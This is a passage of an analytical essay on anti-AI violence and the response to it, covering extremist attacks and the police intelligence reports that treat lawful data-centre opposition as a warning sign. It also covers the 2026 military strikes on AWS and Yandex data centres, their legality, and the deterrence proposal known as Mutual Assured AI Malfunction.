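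The European attacks mostly look like the second form. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network active since 2011, cited the electricity demand of AI data centres as well as the fossil fuel industry when it claimed an attack on Berlin's power cables in January 2026. The network did not form because of AI, but AI gave its members a new justification for a kind of attack they already carried out. The anarchists who set fire to a French data centre site in November 2025 accused its owner of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, so their complaint was about war and state power as much as technology.

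Their publications show the same continuity. Lubrano's *Back to Basics* (2025) describes the return of the anarchist magazine *325*, whose thirteenth issue presents advanced technology as a megamachine that enslaves people. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* also treats anti-technology extremism as an old phenomenon, whose several strands increasingly borrow ideas from one another.

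Members of white supremacist groups in Michigan and Texas have also combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic messages on banners and stickers, according to Exame. However, quoting an anti-technology text does not prove that an attacker is hostile to technology. The University of Oslo notes that the gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, quoted the Unabomber's anti-technology manifesto, but the passages he used criticised leftists.

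The April attacks are better evidence of a new motive, because neither has a known link to an older movement. But they don't clearly fit Lubrano's definition, which requires a belief that the whole technological system must go. The note left in Indianapolis read only "No data centers". The OpenAI suspect reportedly feared that AI would cause human extinction, which someone can believe without opposing other technology, such as cars or power stations. Veilleux-Lepage's broader account fits both cases better. The argument for a distinct new motive still depends heavily on these two incidents. Police had made no arrest in the Indianapolis case by the time of the CSIS study, and the suspect in the OpenAI case has pleaded not guilty.

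Some critics reject the category altogether. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) calls it "absurdly broad" because it lumps together worries about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power. The complaint is fair when the term covers people who merely have these worries, but it does not apply to Lubrano's definition, which also requires a belief that violence is justified.

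The journalist Daniel Boguslaw goes further, arguing in an interview with Hedges, *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, that security agencies need new threat categories to sustain themselves and that academic research on extremism contributes to this. Agencies may well have this incentive, which is a good reason to check their claims carefully. But someone did fire at a councillor's house, and researchers still need a way to describe the motive.

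McCabe takes a position between these views. Both April attacks met the CSIS definition of terrorism, and opposition to AI could become a lasting motive for more. But the study found no organisation directing attacks and no series of independent attackers inspiring one another. It also points out that new technologies do not always lead to violence. The Luddites broke machines, but the Cold War anti-nuclear movement stayed mostly peaceful. According to Exame, the assessment would change if attackers began to coordinate or copy one another's methods, if extremist communities openly supported such violence, or if more people decided that protests and elections could not stop AI.

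This is the most defensible reading of so few cases, but one of the warning signs may already be partly present. Lubrano says the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, which had nothing to do with AI, influenced the OpenAI suspect, who had earlier called for similar attacks on technology executives.

A count of past attacks would help settle the argument, but no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists. Existing databases often give these attacks labels such as "anarchist", "right-wing" or "radical environmentalist". Lubrano notes that researchers have frequently classified even the Unabomber as an environmentalist, and he wants them to recode the old records.

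The missing data also weaken Lubrano's claim that anti-technology violence has been quietly escalating for years. He can list many recent attacks, but this does not show a trend unless someone has searched earlier years just as thoroughly. Recoding could even create a false rise, because researchers now know to look for hostility to AI and can easily find recent statements online. They could reduce this problem by applying the same rules to every year and recording several motives for one attack. Otherwise, researchers might classify the French arson as anarchist in one database and anti-AI in another, and each side could cite the database that supported its view.

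### The danger of treating critics as a threat

Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warn against securitisation, or treating a political or social question as a security threat. Lubrano regards anti-technology extremists as a fringe movement that proportionate intelligence work and policing can contain. He argues that a heavier response would seem to confirm what the extremists already say about technology and oppression. On Veilleux-Lepage's theory, people turn to violence when they believe peaceful options have failed, so officials who put lawful opponents under surveillance make that belief more reasonable. He cites research on anti-nuclear movements which found that governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation.

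But some of Veilleux-Lepage's advice to security agencies fits poorly with this warning. He suggests that analysts track the language of grievance across ideologies, including talk of displacement, lost status and lack of accountability. A laid-off worker might use the same language at a union meeting, so an agency that followed this advice literally would watch many of the people he wants it to leave alone.

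Abrams recommends that agencies collect intelligence only on signs of violent intent and mobilisation. This is practical while the theories remain untested, because analysts can look for preparations for an attack without first deciding whether the person is motivated by opposition to AI, anarchism or anger over water bills.

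## The view that police are treating lawful opposition as extremism

Some US police agencies do not follow Abrams's advice. In 2026 journalists obtained several batches of internal intelligence reports in which some analysts listed protests, boycotts and complaints about electricity bills as signs of danger. Civil-liberties lawyers think this is a serious mistake.

Because opposition is so common, a police force that treats it as a warning sign will mostly suspect people who have only complained. Those people can't correct the reports about them, because the reports are confidential. They can also suffer harm without being charged. For example, a woman who expects the police to read her posts about a new substation may not write them, or may skip the hearing.

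### The leaked reports and a new label

WIRED obtained the largest batch and published its story on 26 May 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into…*, the batch contained more than 1,000 pages from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres across the country. Analysts at a New York police intelligence bureau predicted that the "chaotic atmosphere" around AI over the next five years might fuel large protests, which could turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity".

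WIRED found no mention of this kind of extremism in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism. Agencies may have good reasons to use a new term internally before publishing it, but without a public definition, outsiders cannot tell whom it covers. The agencies also seem to apply it broadly. The New York analysts discussed Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI and alleged links to several murders. Several fusion centres were tracking town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. Lubrano's narrower definition would exclude those residents.

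Some of the reports also mix very different dangers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes analysts at a Western Pennsylvania fusion centre, who wrote that state-sponsored groups, criminals and environmental extremists "may target U.S. data centers" and also mentioned cryptocurrency mining and front companies. A data centre needs different precautions against a foreign intelligence service, a fraudster and an arsonist, so a single warning about all three is of little use to the people guarding it.

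Critics worry about how the government might use such a loose category. Gizmodo points to a memorandum from President Trump that calls for investigations of political violence, with a focus on groups tied to "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". The worry is reasonable, because a government that has already singled out political views can do more harm with a vague label. However, Gizmodo does not show that the memorandum led to the data-centre reports. Reporters have also quoted only a few paragraphs out of more than 1,000 pages, and they tend to choose the most striking ones.

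A report from the US Capitol Police was more careful than most. Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* describes the April 2026 report, which the force's intelligence bureau wrote after the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's home. The analysts quoted one social media user who promised "thousands more rounds" if politicians kept voting for data centres, and another who called threatening politicians "logical". They judged that neither post was an actionable threat, and wrote that the force was not investigating any threats to members of Congress over data centres.

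Klippenstein treats this admission as a sign that the note had no purpose, but readers benefit from learning that someone has attacked a local politician and that the police know of no similar threat to Congress. His objection to the rest of the note is stronger. The note also listed ordinary reasons for opposing data centres, such as energy costs and job losses, and the bureau sent it to police organisations and fusion centres across the country. A full page of the note covered threats against OpenAI's chief executive, whom the Capitol Police do not protect.

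### The Philadelphia bulletin

More of the Philadelphia bulletin's text is public. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote the bulletin. It had "medium confidence" in a threat but knew of no specific plans. In a court complaint, the civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) counts 80 fusion centres, which states run with money, training and staff from DHS.

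The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) made the bulletin public on 1 June. The analysts had apparently written it on 4 December 2025, and about three of its 13 pages concerned data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer said in *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could…* (2026) that it could not independently verify the document. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, declined to comment on the bulletin but defended such assessments in general.

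The analysts' main judgement was that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres and posed a physical and cyber threat to the region. The police use the term for people with very different ideologies, from white supremacists to anarchists. Some of them plausibly were interested, since anarchists had set fire to a French data centre site the month before. But people can be interested in an attack without being willing or able to carry it out, and the published passages contain no evidence that anyone near Philadelphia was both willing and able.

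The analysts drew on online news articles, a journal article and DHS reports on material from the internet. Some of their examples were very weak. One was an anonymous post on a Philadelphia anarchist blog that called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", a reference to a revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The post urged readers to attack but named no target, and its illustration showed a cartoonish old computer with arrows stuck in it.

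Other examples deserved more attention. Someone had posted a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage AI data centres on a local Facebook account. The Intercept found versions of the meme elsewhere that weren't about any specific site. But according to the analysts, commenters on the local copy had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". Other users had written about burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives. An investigator could reasonably want to know more about these people, especially those who named a site.

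The analysts also repeated online talk of attacks with chemical, biological and nuclear material. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil-rights lawyer, told The Intercept that this looked like an attempt to "hype up the threat". He is probably right about this part of the bulletin. People online have discussed almost every kind of attack, so officers need to know whether anyone could carry out the ones being discussed.

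The analysts predicted that extremists would "likely escalate their targeting" to disable AI data centres, although the lack of any known plan should have limited their conclusion. The word "escalate" implies that the targeting had already begun, but the local evidence for this in the published passages consists of online posts and comments.

The analysts then listed signs that the threat might be increasing in the short term. These were "more disruptive First Amendment activity", small acts of vandalism, online calls to boycott or protest against local data centres, and extensive criticism of higher utility bills. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly. Apart from vandalism and some forms of disruption, everything on the list is lawful.

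A sign is useful as a warning only if it is more common before attacks than it is elsewhere. Analysts can measure this with a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(sign | attack coming) / P(sign | no attack coming)

When they see the sign, they multiply the odds of an attack by this ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone will attack one disputed project in 1,000. Residents complain about their bills at 95% of the projects that someone later attacks, and at 90% of the others. The ratio is about 1.06, so hearing the complaints should raise an officer's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.06 in 1,000.

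Suppose that vandals strike at 30% of the projects that someone later attacks and at 5% of the others. Vandalism is then six times as common at the projects that are later attacked, which raises the estimated chance of an attack on a vandalised project to about 6 in 1,000. Vandalism might therefore belong on the list, and the police should investigate it anyway because it is a crime.

Protests are harder to assess. A bitter dispute may encourage a potential attacker. But if Veilleux-Lepage is right that people turn to violence after losing faith in peaceful methods, a large protest may be a reassuring sign that residents still think protests work. The published passages contain no data to support either interpretation.

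The analysts may have been using "threat" loosely, to include crowds and blocked roads that the police have to plan for. They did expect "significant pushback" against three proposed data centres nearby. If that is what they meant, they should have covered protests in a separate document, because officers who read about them in a warning about violent extremists may well connect the two.

The Intercept's headline also goes further than its evidence. In the published passages, analysts cite public posts and suggest watching for disruptive protest. The passages do not show whether officers followed particular critics, and Gripp declined to say whether the police were still monitoring discussion of data centres.

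Hetznecker sees the bulletin as part of a long history of police suspicion towards dissent. Fusion centres have previously issued warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised because the state's homeland security office had hired a private firm that produced alarming reports on groups including anti-fracking activists.

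### How a photograph becomes a suspicious activity report

A suspicious activity report describes behaviour that a police officer or member of the public thinks might be linked to crime or terrorism. The person reporting it does not need evidence of a crime. An analyst typically then decides whether to share the report with other agencies. Police want to collect small observations from different places because two incidents that look harmless separately may be more worrying together.

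The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center lists "observation" and "photography" of AI data centres as suspicious activities, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). Someone planning an attack may well look at the site first, and photography is one of the few preparations a guard could notice.

But nearly everyone who photographs a data centre has a different reason. A resident who thinks construction is muddying her well might park on the public road on three Saturdays, photograph the trucks and the drainage ditch, and take the pictures to the planning board. A guard who sees only a stranger who keeps coming back with a camera might report her for gathering the evidence she needs to oppose the project lawfully.

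Spencer Reynolds, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund lawyer, calls suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable". He told WIRED that they often describe vague or innocent behaviour, and that loose standards and the large number of reports let officers see what they want to see. He fears that the police will watch and prosecute more people who lawfully oppose the industry. The number of reports is also a problem for the police, because an analyst sorting through hundreds about photographers may miss one about someone trying to break in.

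Agencies could reduce this problem by requiring something more than photography before they share a report, such as a threat or an attempt to enter the site by the same person. They might miss a careful attacker who had only taken photographs, but a photograph alone would give them little basis for telling that attacker from the resident with the muddy well.

### Arrests at public meetings

US police arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centres between January and 4 August 2026, according to *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting against data centers* (Morales, 2026). Most had acted peacefully, and most had broken only "petty rules". Officers arrested one person who had spoken for a few seconds over the time limit.

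In Kansas, police dragged a teacher out of a city meeting about data centres for clapping during a presentation, and charged the teacher with interfering with the police. Gault (2026) reported in *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting* that the town had dropped the case by late August. The dismissal was "without prejudice", according to Tom's Hardware's *Kansas town drops charges against teacher who clapped during public hearings*, which means that prosecutors could file the charge again.

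A case in Imperial County, California, also began with applause. One resident held up what he said were the signatures needed to recall the chair of the county board, and told her, "Count your days." Another man cheered and clapped. He says an officer then forced him to leave without giving a reason, and police arrested him outside, according to the news site ArcaMax. The sheriff's office has sent the case to the district attorney for review. The speaker was almost certainly talking about the chair's days in office, because he was holding a recall petition, but the same words would sound like a threat in an anonymous email.

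Thirty-seven arrests are few for a movement with more than 300,000 members by one tracker's count, or about one arrest for every 8,000 people. The effect on participation may be larger than that ratio suggests, because a video of an officer removing someone for clapping can discourage people who were not at the meeting. No good measure exists of how many people stay away, but opponents still won most local ballot measures in November.

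Critics sometimes treat the arrests and the intelligence reports as parts of a single strategy. The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes*, an opinion column in a conservative outlet, accuses the authorities of inventing a vague threat and using it to justify surveillance and arrests. Such objections therefore come from the right as well as the left. But the accounts of the Kansas and Imperial County arrests do not link them to any intelligence report, and an impatient official and an overeager officer would explain them just as well. Defence lawyers could test for a link by asking whether the officers had read such a report beforehand, and whether they treated noisy people at other meetings differently.

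### Threats against officials and developers

Local officials have good reasons to want police protection. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report that officials were facing threats as opposition to data centres grew nationwide. Jennifer Zink resigned from a Michigan board, citing threats that followed a dispute over a data centre, although the board had voted against rezoning farmland for it. According to the Miami Herald, the dispute ended in a settlement, construction went ahead, and residents tried to recall board members.

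Imperial County deputies also arrested a 22-year-old El Centro man, who faces a felony charge. County officials say he used a Facebook group to make explicit threats of violence against a data centre developer. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, a fusion centre on the other side of the country, published the news on its website as *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. If the accusation is true, the deputies were right to act, and Reynolds' criticism of vague reports would not apply. However, the county's statement did not specify the alleged threats, so readers cannot judge how serious they were.

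Threats can drive officials out of public life, much as surveillance can discourage residents from taking part. The police can deal with many threats without monitoring public debate, because officials can forward the messages they receive. The best argument for some monitoring is that victims cannot forward threats made in online groups they never visit. This argument supports searching for threats against particular people and sites. It gives the police no reason to collect complaints about electricity bills, and only a weak reason to collect the trolling remarks that Rita Katz finds informative.

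### The police reply

Gripp says the Philadelphia centre's assessments provide "situational awareness" and are not meant to portray lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. He says the centre respects people's right to protest. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and crimes that break federal law or threaten national security.

The critics mainly object that the analysts presented lawful opposition as a sign of extremist violence. Gripp is right that the published passages do not call protests or boycotts crimes, but an officer who believes lawful opposition is such a sign may treat protesters with more suspicion even if he knows they are breaking no law.

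"Situational awareness" also does not justify everything in the bulletin. If the police know when a rally will take place and roughly how many people will come, they can decide how many officers to send. It is much less clear how an officer should use the information that residents are criticising their utility bills.

The police could make a stronger argument from their failure before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a majority report, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) found that the FBI kept downplaying the danger as worrying reports came in. FBI officials repeatedly noted that they had "identified no credible or verified threat". DHS analysts had seen online comments about using weapons and targeting police and the Capitol, and had seen people discussing plans to gather in Virginia and drive to Washington armed. After a failure like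 that, analysts may be reluctant to ignore violent posts just because they have not found a detailed plan.

But the posts before 6 January were much more specific than most of the Philadelphia examples. People named a building and discussed how to travel there together, carrying weapons. The comments about the Berwick site are the closest equivalent in the Philadelphia bulletin, but even there the analysts reported no plan. The failure before 6 January is a reason to investigate specific threats more seriously, which is harder when analysts mix them with memes and complaints about bills.

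Fear of blame could also explain why analysts write such broad warnings. If they fail to mention a danger and someone then burns down a data centre, investigators may ask them why. They are much less likely to get in trouble for predicting an attack that never happens. Cautious analysts could therefore write vague and alarming reports without wanting to suppress opposition to AI.

The Philadelphia analysts could have written a much shorter and more useful warning. They could have reported that Facebook users had discussed the proposed Berwick site as a target, and said they knew of no plan to attack it. They could also have told the developer whom to contact about further threats and reminded officers that peaceful opposition is not a warning sign.

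### Lawsuits over surveillance records

Two groups have sued for records that could show how agencies monitor political activity. The ACLU sued in 2024 for documents on how fusion centres and Joint Terrorism Task Forces (FBI-led teams of federal and local investigators) monitor protesters and communities of colour. Six months later, it said the FBI and DHS had not produced any records. That lawsuit began before the data-centre reports and does not specifically concern them.

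The Steady State, a group of former national-security officials, asked DHS on 6 April 2026 for records on how it collects and uses surveillance data on Americans and how it defines terms such as "domestic terrorism" and "anti-American". According to the group's *Lawsuit Seeks DHS Records on Tracking of Americans’ First Amendment Activity*, DHS had to respond by 4 May but has provided no documents. The definitions could help residents find out whether DHS thinks a boycott or a disruptive protest makes someone a potential terrorist, though this lawsuit is not about data centres either.

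## The view that hostile states are the larger danger

Some security analysts think hostile states are a larger danger to data centres than residents or lone extremists. An arsonist has to reach the site, can usually damage only part of it and may go to prison. A government can strike from hundreds of kilometres away and attack again the following week. It may also have a military reason to attack, because armies increasingly run their software on commercial cloud services.

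War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (September 2025) argued that the risk of physical attack was high "despite the lack of precedent", although Microsoft had already reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. Many more attacks followed in 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British research group, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October. By comparison, the anarchists who set a fire in France in November 2025 hit a site still under construction, and the gunman in Indianapolis fired at a house.

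### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can normally keep operating if one fails.

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, "objects" struck a data centre in one of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power while they worked, according to the AWS service dashboard quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by 3 March AWS had confirmed direct drone hits on two of its UAE facilities and damage to a site in Bahrain from a drone that struck nearby.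 The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for attacking Amazon's site in Bahrain. They said they chose it because of the company's ties to US military operations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*.

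AWS at first expected to restore connections within several hours, but the next day it said "at least a day". On 30 April, when its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, it told customers to expect recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

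On 15 September AWS said it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The company was still working on the other two UAE zones and did not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

Most customers had already restored their services in other regions, from backups or from copies they could still reach. AWS has not published how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

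The outage affected people who did not use AWS directly. Snowflake, a data company, wrote in its AWS incident report that customers might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage their data. EnterpriseAM reported that in early March AWS's main storage service was improving for new files but could not reliably retrieve files saved before the strikes.

Accounts of the wider disruption differ. Jain (2026), in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*, writes that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi reportedly could not pay for taxis, order food or open banking apps. The Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, mentions only that the outages affected some banking operations. The Reuters account is safer to rely on, because Jain gives no source for the figure of millions.

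The strikes also exposed a weakness in how cloud companies plan for failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two zones has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given month. If the failures are unrelated, both zones will fail in the same month only once in 10,000 months on average. But an enemy who has hit one zone may well try to hit the other, which makes a double failure more likely. AWS said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

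### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with email, taxis, a cloud service and the language model YandexGPT. On 8 October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit its data centre at Sasovo, in Ryazan region, starting a fire and forcing the company to suspend operations there. The site held tens of thousands of servers and two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026).

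Two more strikes followed within days. On 9 October Yandex said several modules of its Kaluga data centre were completely out of action. On 11 October drone strikes shut down the data centre in Vladimir, which housed the third supercomputer. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that the Vladimir strikes also damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city.

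More than 80 services failed or slowed after the third strike, including the interface through which other companies use YandexGPT. Users had already reported trouble with Yandex's email, file storage and payments after the Sasovo strike, though the company said its key consumer services were still running. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* lists Russian Railways and several news outlets among the outside organisations affected. A bus operator near Moscow stopped selling tickets online.

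Yandex restored its services by moving them. Its cloud division arranged for three competitors to take customers' data and services faster than usual, according to *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the newspaper Kommersant. By the time a new site opened on 23 October, engineers had recovered 90.47% of cloud customers' data, the business daily Vedomosti reported in *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026). By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, the main functions of every service were available again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

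Yandex recovered 97.16% of customer data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company said it could not restore the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had kept no backups on its platform. By December, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files in its file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

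The recovery times reported for Yandex (three weeks) and AWS (more than six months) measure different things. Yandex took three weeks to bring services back from other buildings. AWS needed more than six months to restore the damaged zones themselves, but most of its customers were working again from other regions long before September. Yandex may need much longer to replace its buildings. The Kommersant estimates put the lost capacity at about 115 megawatts and the time to construct a new data centre at about a year and a half.

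The supercomputers apparently survived. Tom's Hardware had thought this unlikely because the fire was so large, but ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* reports Yandex's later statement that none of the three was damaged and that it was setting them up again at other sites. Yandex is the only source for this and has an interest in reassuring investors and customers, and no outsider seems to have inspected the machines.

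We would have learned little about an attack on a leading AI company even if these Yandex computers had been destroyed. Yandex built them in 2020 and 2021, and the best ranked only 101st in the world in June 2026. In all three strikes together, Yandex lost about a ninth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for one campus at New Carlisle, Indiana.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, which normally include commercial data centres. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions treats an object as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most governments accept this definition as binding on everyone.

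Kubo Mačák, a specialist in this area of law, applied the test to Yandex. He thinks a data centre might qualify if it stored military intelligence or ran AI tools for the armed forces, but not if it only hosted propaganda accounts or bot networks. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* summarises his comments to Politico.

In a hypothetical case, an army rents 2% of the servers in a building and uses them to analyse reconnaissance images. A hospital group, a bank and thousands of small firms rent the rest. The army's use contributes to its operations, so the building meets the first part of the test. The second part depends on what the army would lose. If it has no other copy of the system, an attack might leave it unable to analyse the images during an offensive. If a duplicate in another city takes over within minutes, the attacker gains very little.

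Even if a building passes both parts, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. In the invented case, the attacker would have to count the people inside and next door, and any patients whom doctors could not treat without their records. If the army has a duplicate system and the small firms do not, civilians would bear most of the loss.

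Lawyers disagree about how much of that loss counts. Wrecked servers are clearly damaged objects, but many doubt that the data on them, such as the files customers permanently lost in Bahrain, is legally an "object". A day without card payments is even harder to fit into the rule, which mentions death, injury and damage but not inconvenience or lost business.

Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, believes the strikes on Yandex probably broke the law. Politico reported that Ukraine meant to disrupt military planning and communications, which could meet the legal test if Russian forces relied on those buildings. Outsiders don't know whether they did. The Sasovo case is particularly unclear because the data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russian defence companies and is under British sanctions. According to the Kyiv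 Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, the plant, the data centre or both may have been the target. If Ukraine was aiming at the plant, the damage to the data centre would be incidental, and the legal question would be whether it was excessive.

The Iranian justification has a different weakness. Under the law, each building must be judged separately, and a contract with an army does not make all of a company's property a lawful target. *When data centres become targets of war*, by Mor and Kaushik, points to Amazon's cloud contract with Israel and to US military intelligence work that used an AI model running on AWS. It concludes that the line between technology company and military partner has disappeared, along with the protection it gave. But neither the paper nor the Revolutionary Guards' reported statement shows what military work was being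 done at the damaged Gulf sites.

### Smoke, water and the people next door

Companies and reporters have mostly measured the damage in lost services, but CEOBS is concerned about the pollution. Data centres are often in populated areas, and CEOBS researcher Eoghan Darbyshire argues that the risks an attack poses to people living nearby are poorly understood. He opens his article with a photograph of smoke rising behind blocks of flats during a Yandex fire.

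Data centres contain plastics, batteries and refrigerants, and many store diesel for their generators. These can produce toxic smoke when they burn, and firefighting water can carry contaminants into drains and soil. It is unclear how much of this happened in the Gulf or in Russia, because investigators would need air, water and soil samples from near the sites, where fighting may continue.

When the strikes on Vladimir cut the city's electricity, people in the affected areas also lost heating and water. By Sunday morning, crews had restored the heating, the water and about 80% of the power.

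### Threatening a rival's data centres to deter it

A government might also threaten to disable a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

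Their argument starts with a government that sees a rival racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. If the rival succeeds, it may be able to dominate every other country, or it may lose control of the system and put everyone in danger. Either prospect gives the government a strong reason to intervene, and the authors think it could do so fairly easily. It might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to strikes on data centres. A rival that expects this should decide that the race is not worth starting.

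The authors think that this standoff already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They recommend that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build large AI data centres away from cities and let one another verify how the sites are being used.

A simple calculation shows how much the argument demands. Let G be what a country gains if its race succeeds, C what it loses if others sabotage the attempt, R the value of holding back, and q the chance that others detect the project and stop it. The country will race if

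(1 − q)G − qC > R

With invented values of 100 for G, 20 for C and 10 for R, rivals must have at least a 75% chance of stopping the project to deter it. If G, the value of the prize, is 1,000, they need a chance of about 97%. So if superintelligence would be decisive, as the authors believe, rivals have a stronger reason to threaten sabotage, but the threat is less likely to work.

Most critics doubt that q could be so high. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments cannot see one another's progress clearly, have no obvious threshold for acting and might delay a project only briefly. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect, since nobody can miss a nuclear attack. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a country threatens to retaliate after an attack under mutual assured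 destruction, whereas under MAIM it would have to attack first, possibly on the soil of a nuclear power. The target might not believe the threat, or might respond to a strike by going to war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that a government does not need perfect knowledge of a rival's project, because very large efforts involve many people and are hard to hide. They also argue that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear red lines, and that the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race could end in one country's dominance or in a loss of control. The danger of the alternatives is a good reason to want deterrence to work, but it does not make a threat more believable.

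The strikes of 2026 offer some evidence about what threats and strikes can achieve, though they are not a direct test, because neither Iran nor Ukraine was publicly trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. If Yandex's account is correct, an attacker can shut down a data centre without destroying its AI computers. Mutual vulnerability did not keep Russia and Ukraine from attacking each other's data centres. Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies in the weeks before the Sasovo strike, and Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, described his country's response as "mirror-like". But the two countries had been at war for years, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how rivals at peace would act.

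Iran has come closest to using threats in the way the theory describes. In late March the Revolutionary Guards publicly named 18 companies as potential targets. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned regional governments not to provide money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks. The threats seem to have affected where companies build more than whether they build. Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The UAE is considering spreading its largest planned campus across the country.

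Investors may be less confident in private. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* notes that OpenAI has not signed a lease for its planned share of that campus more than a year after the announcement. The delay could have other causes.

Proposals like MAIM concern action by states, though readers sometimes confuse them with calls for private violence. The best-known proposal misread this way is a 2023 article in *TIME* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an international agreement to halt the largest training runs and said that governments should be willing to enforce it with an airstrike on a rogue data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors were likewise writing about deterrence between states. Unlike someone who sets fire to a local data centre, a government can announce its conditions, negotiate and call off an attack if the other side complies.

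Despite this distinction, the proposals may still be harmful or unlawful. The UN Charter generally forbids a country to use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and claiming self-defence against a rival's progress in AI would be very controversial. But an analyst who finds someone sharing *Superintelligence Strategy* online has no sign from this that the person is planning an attack, only that they are interested in foreign policy.

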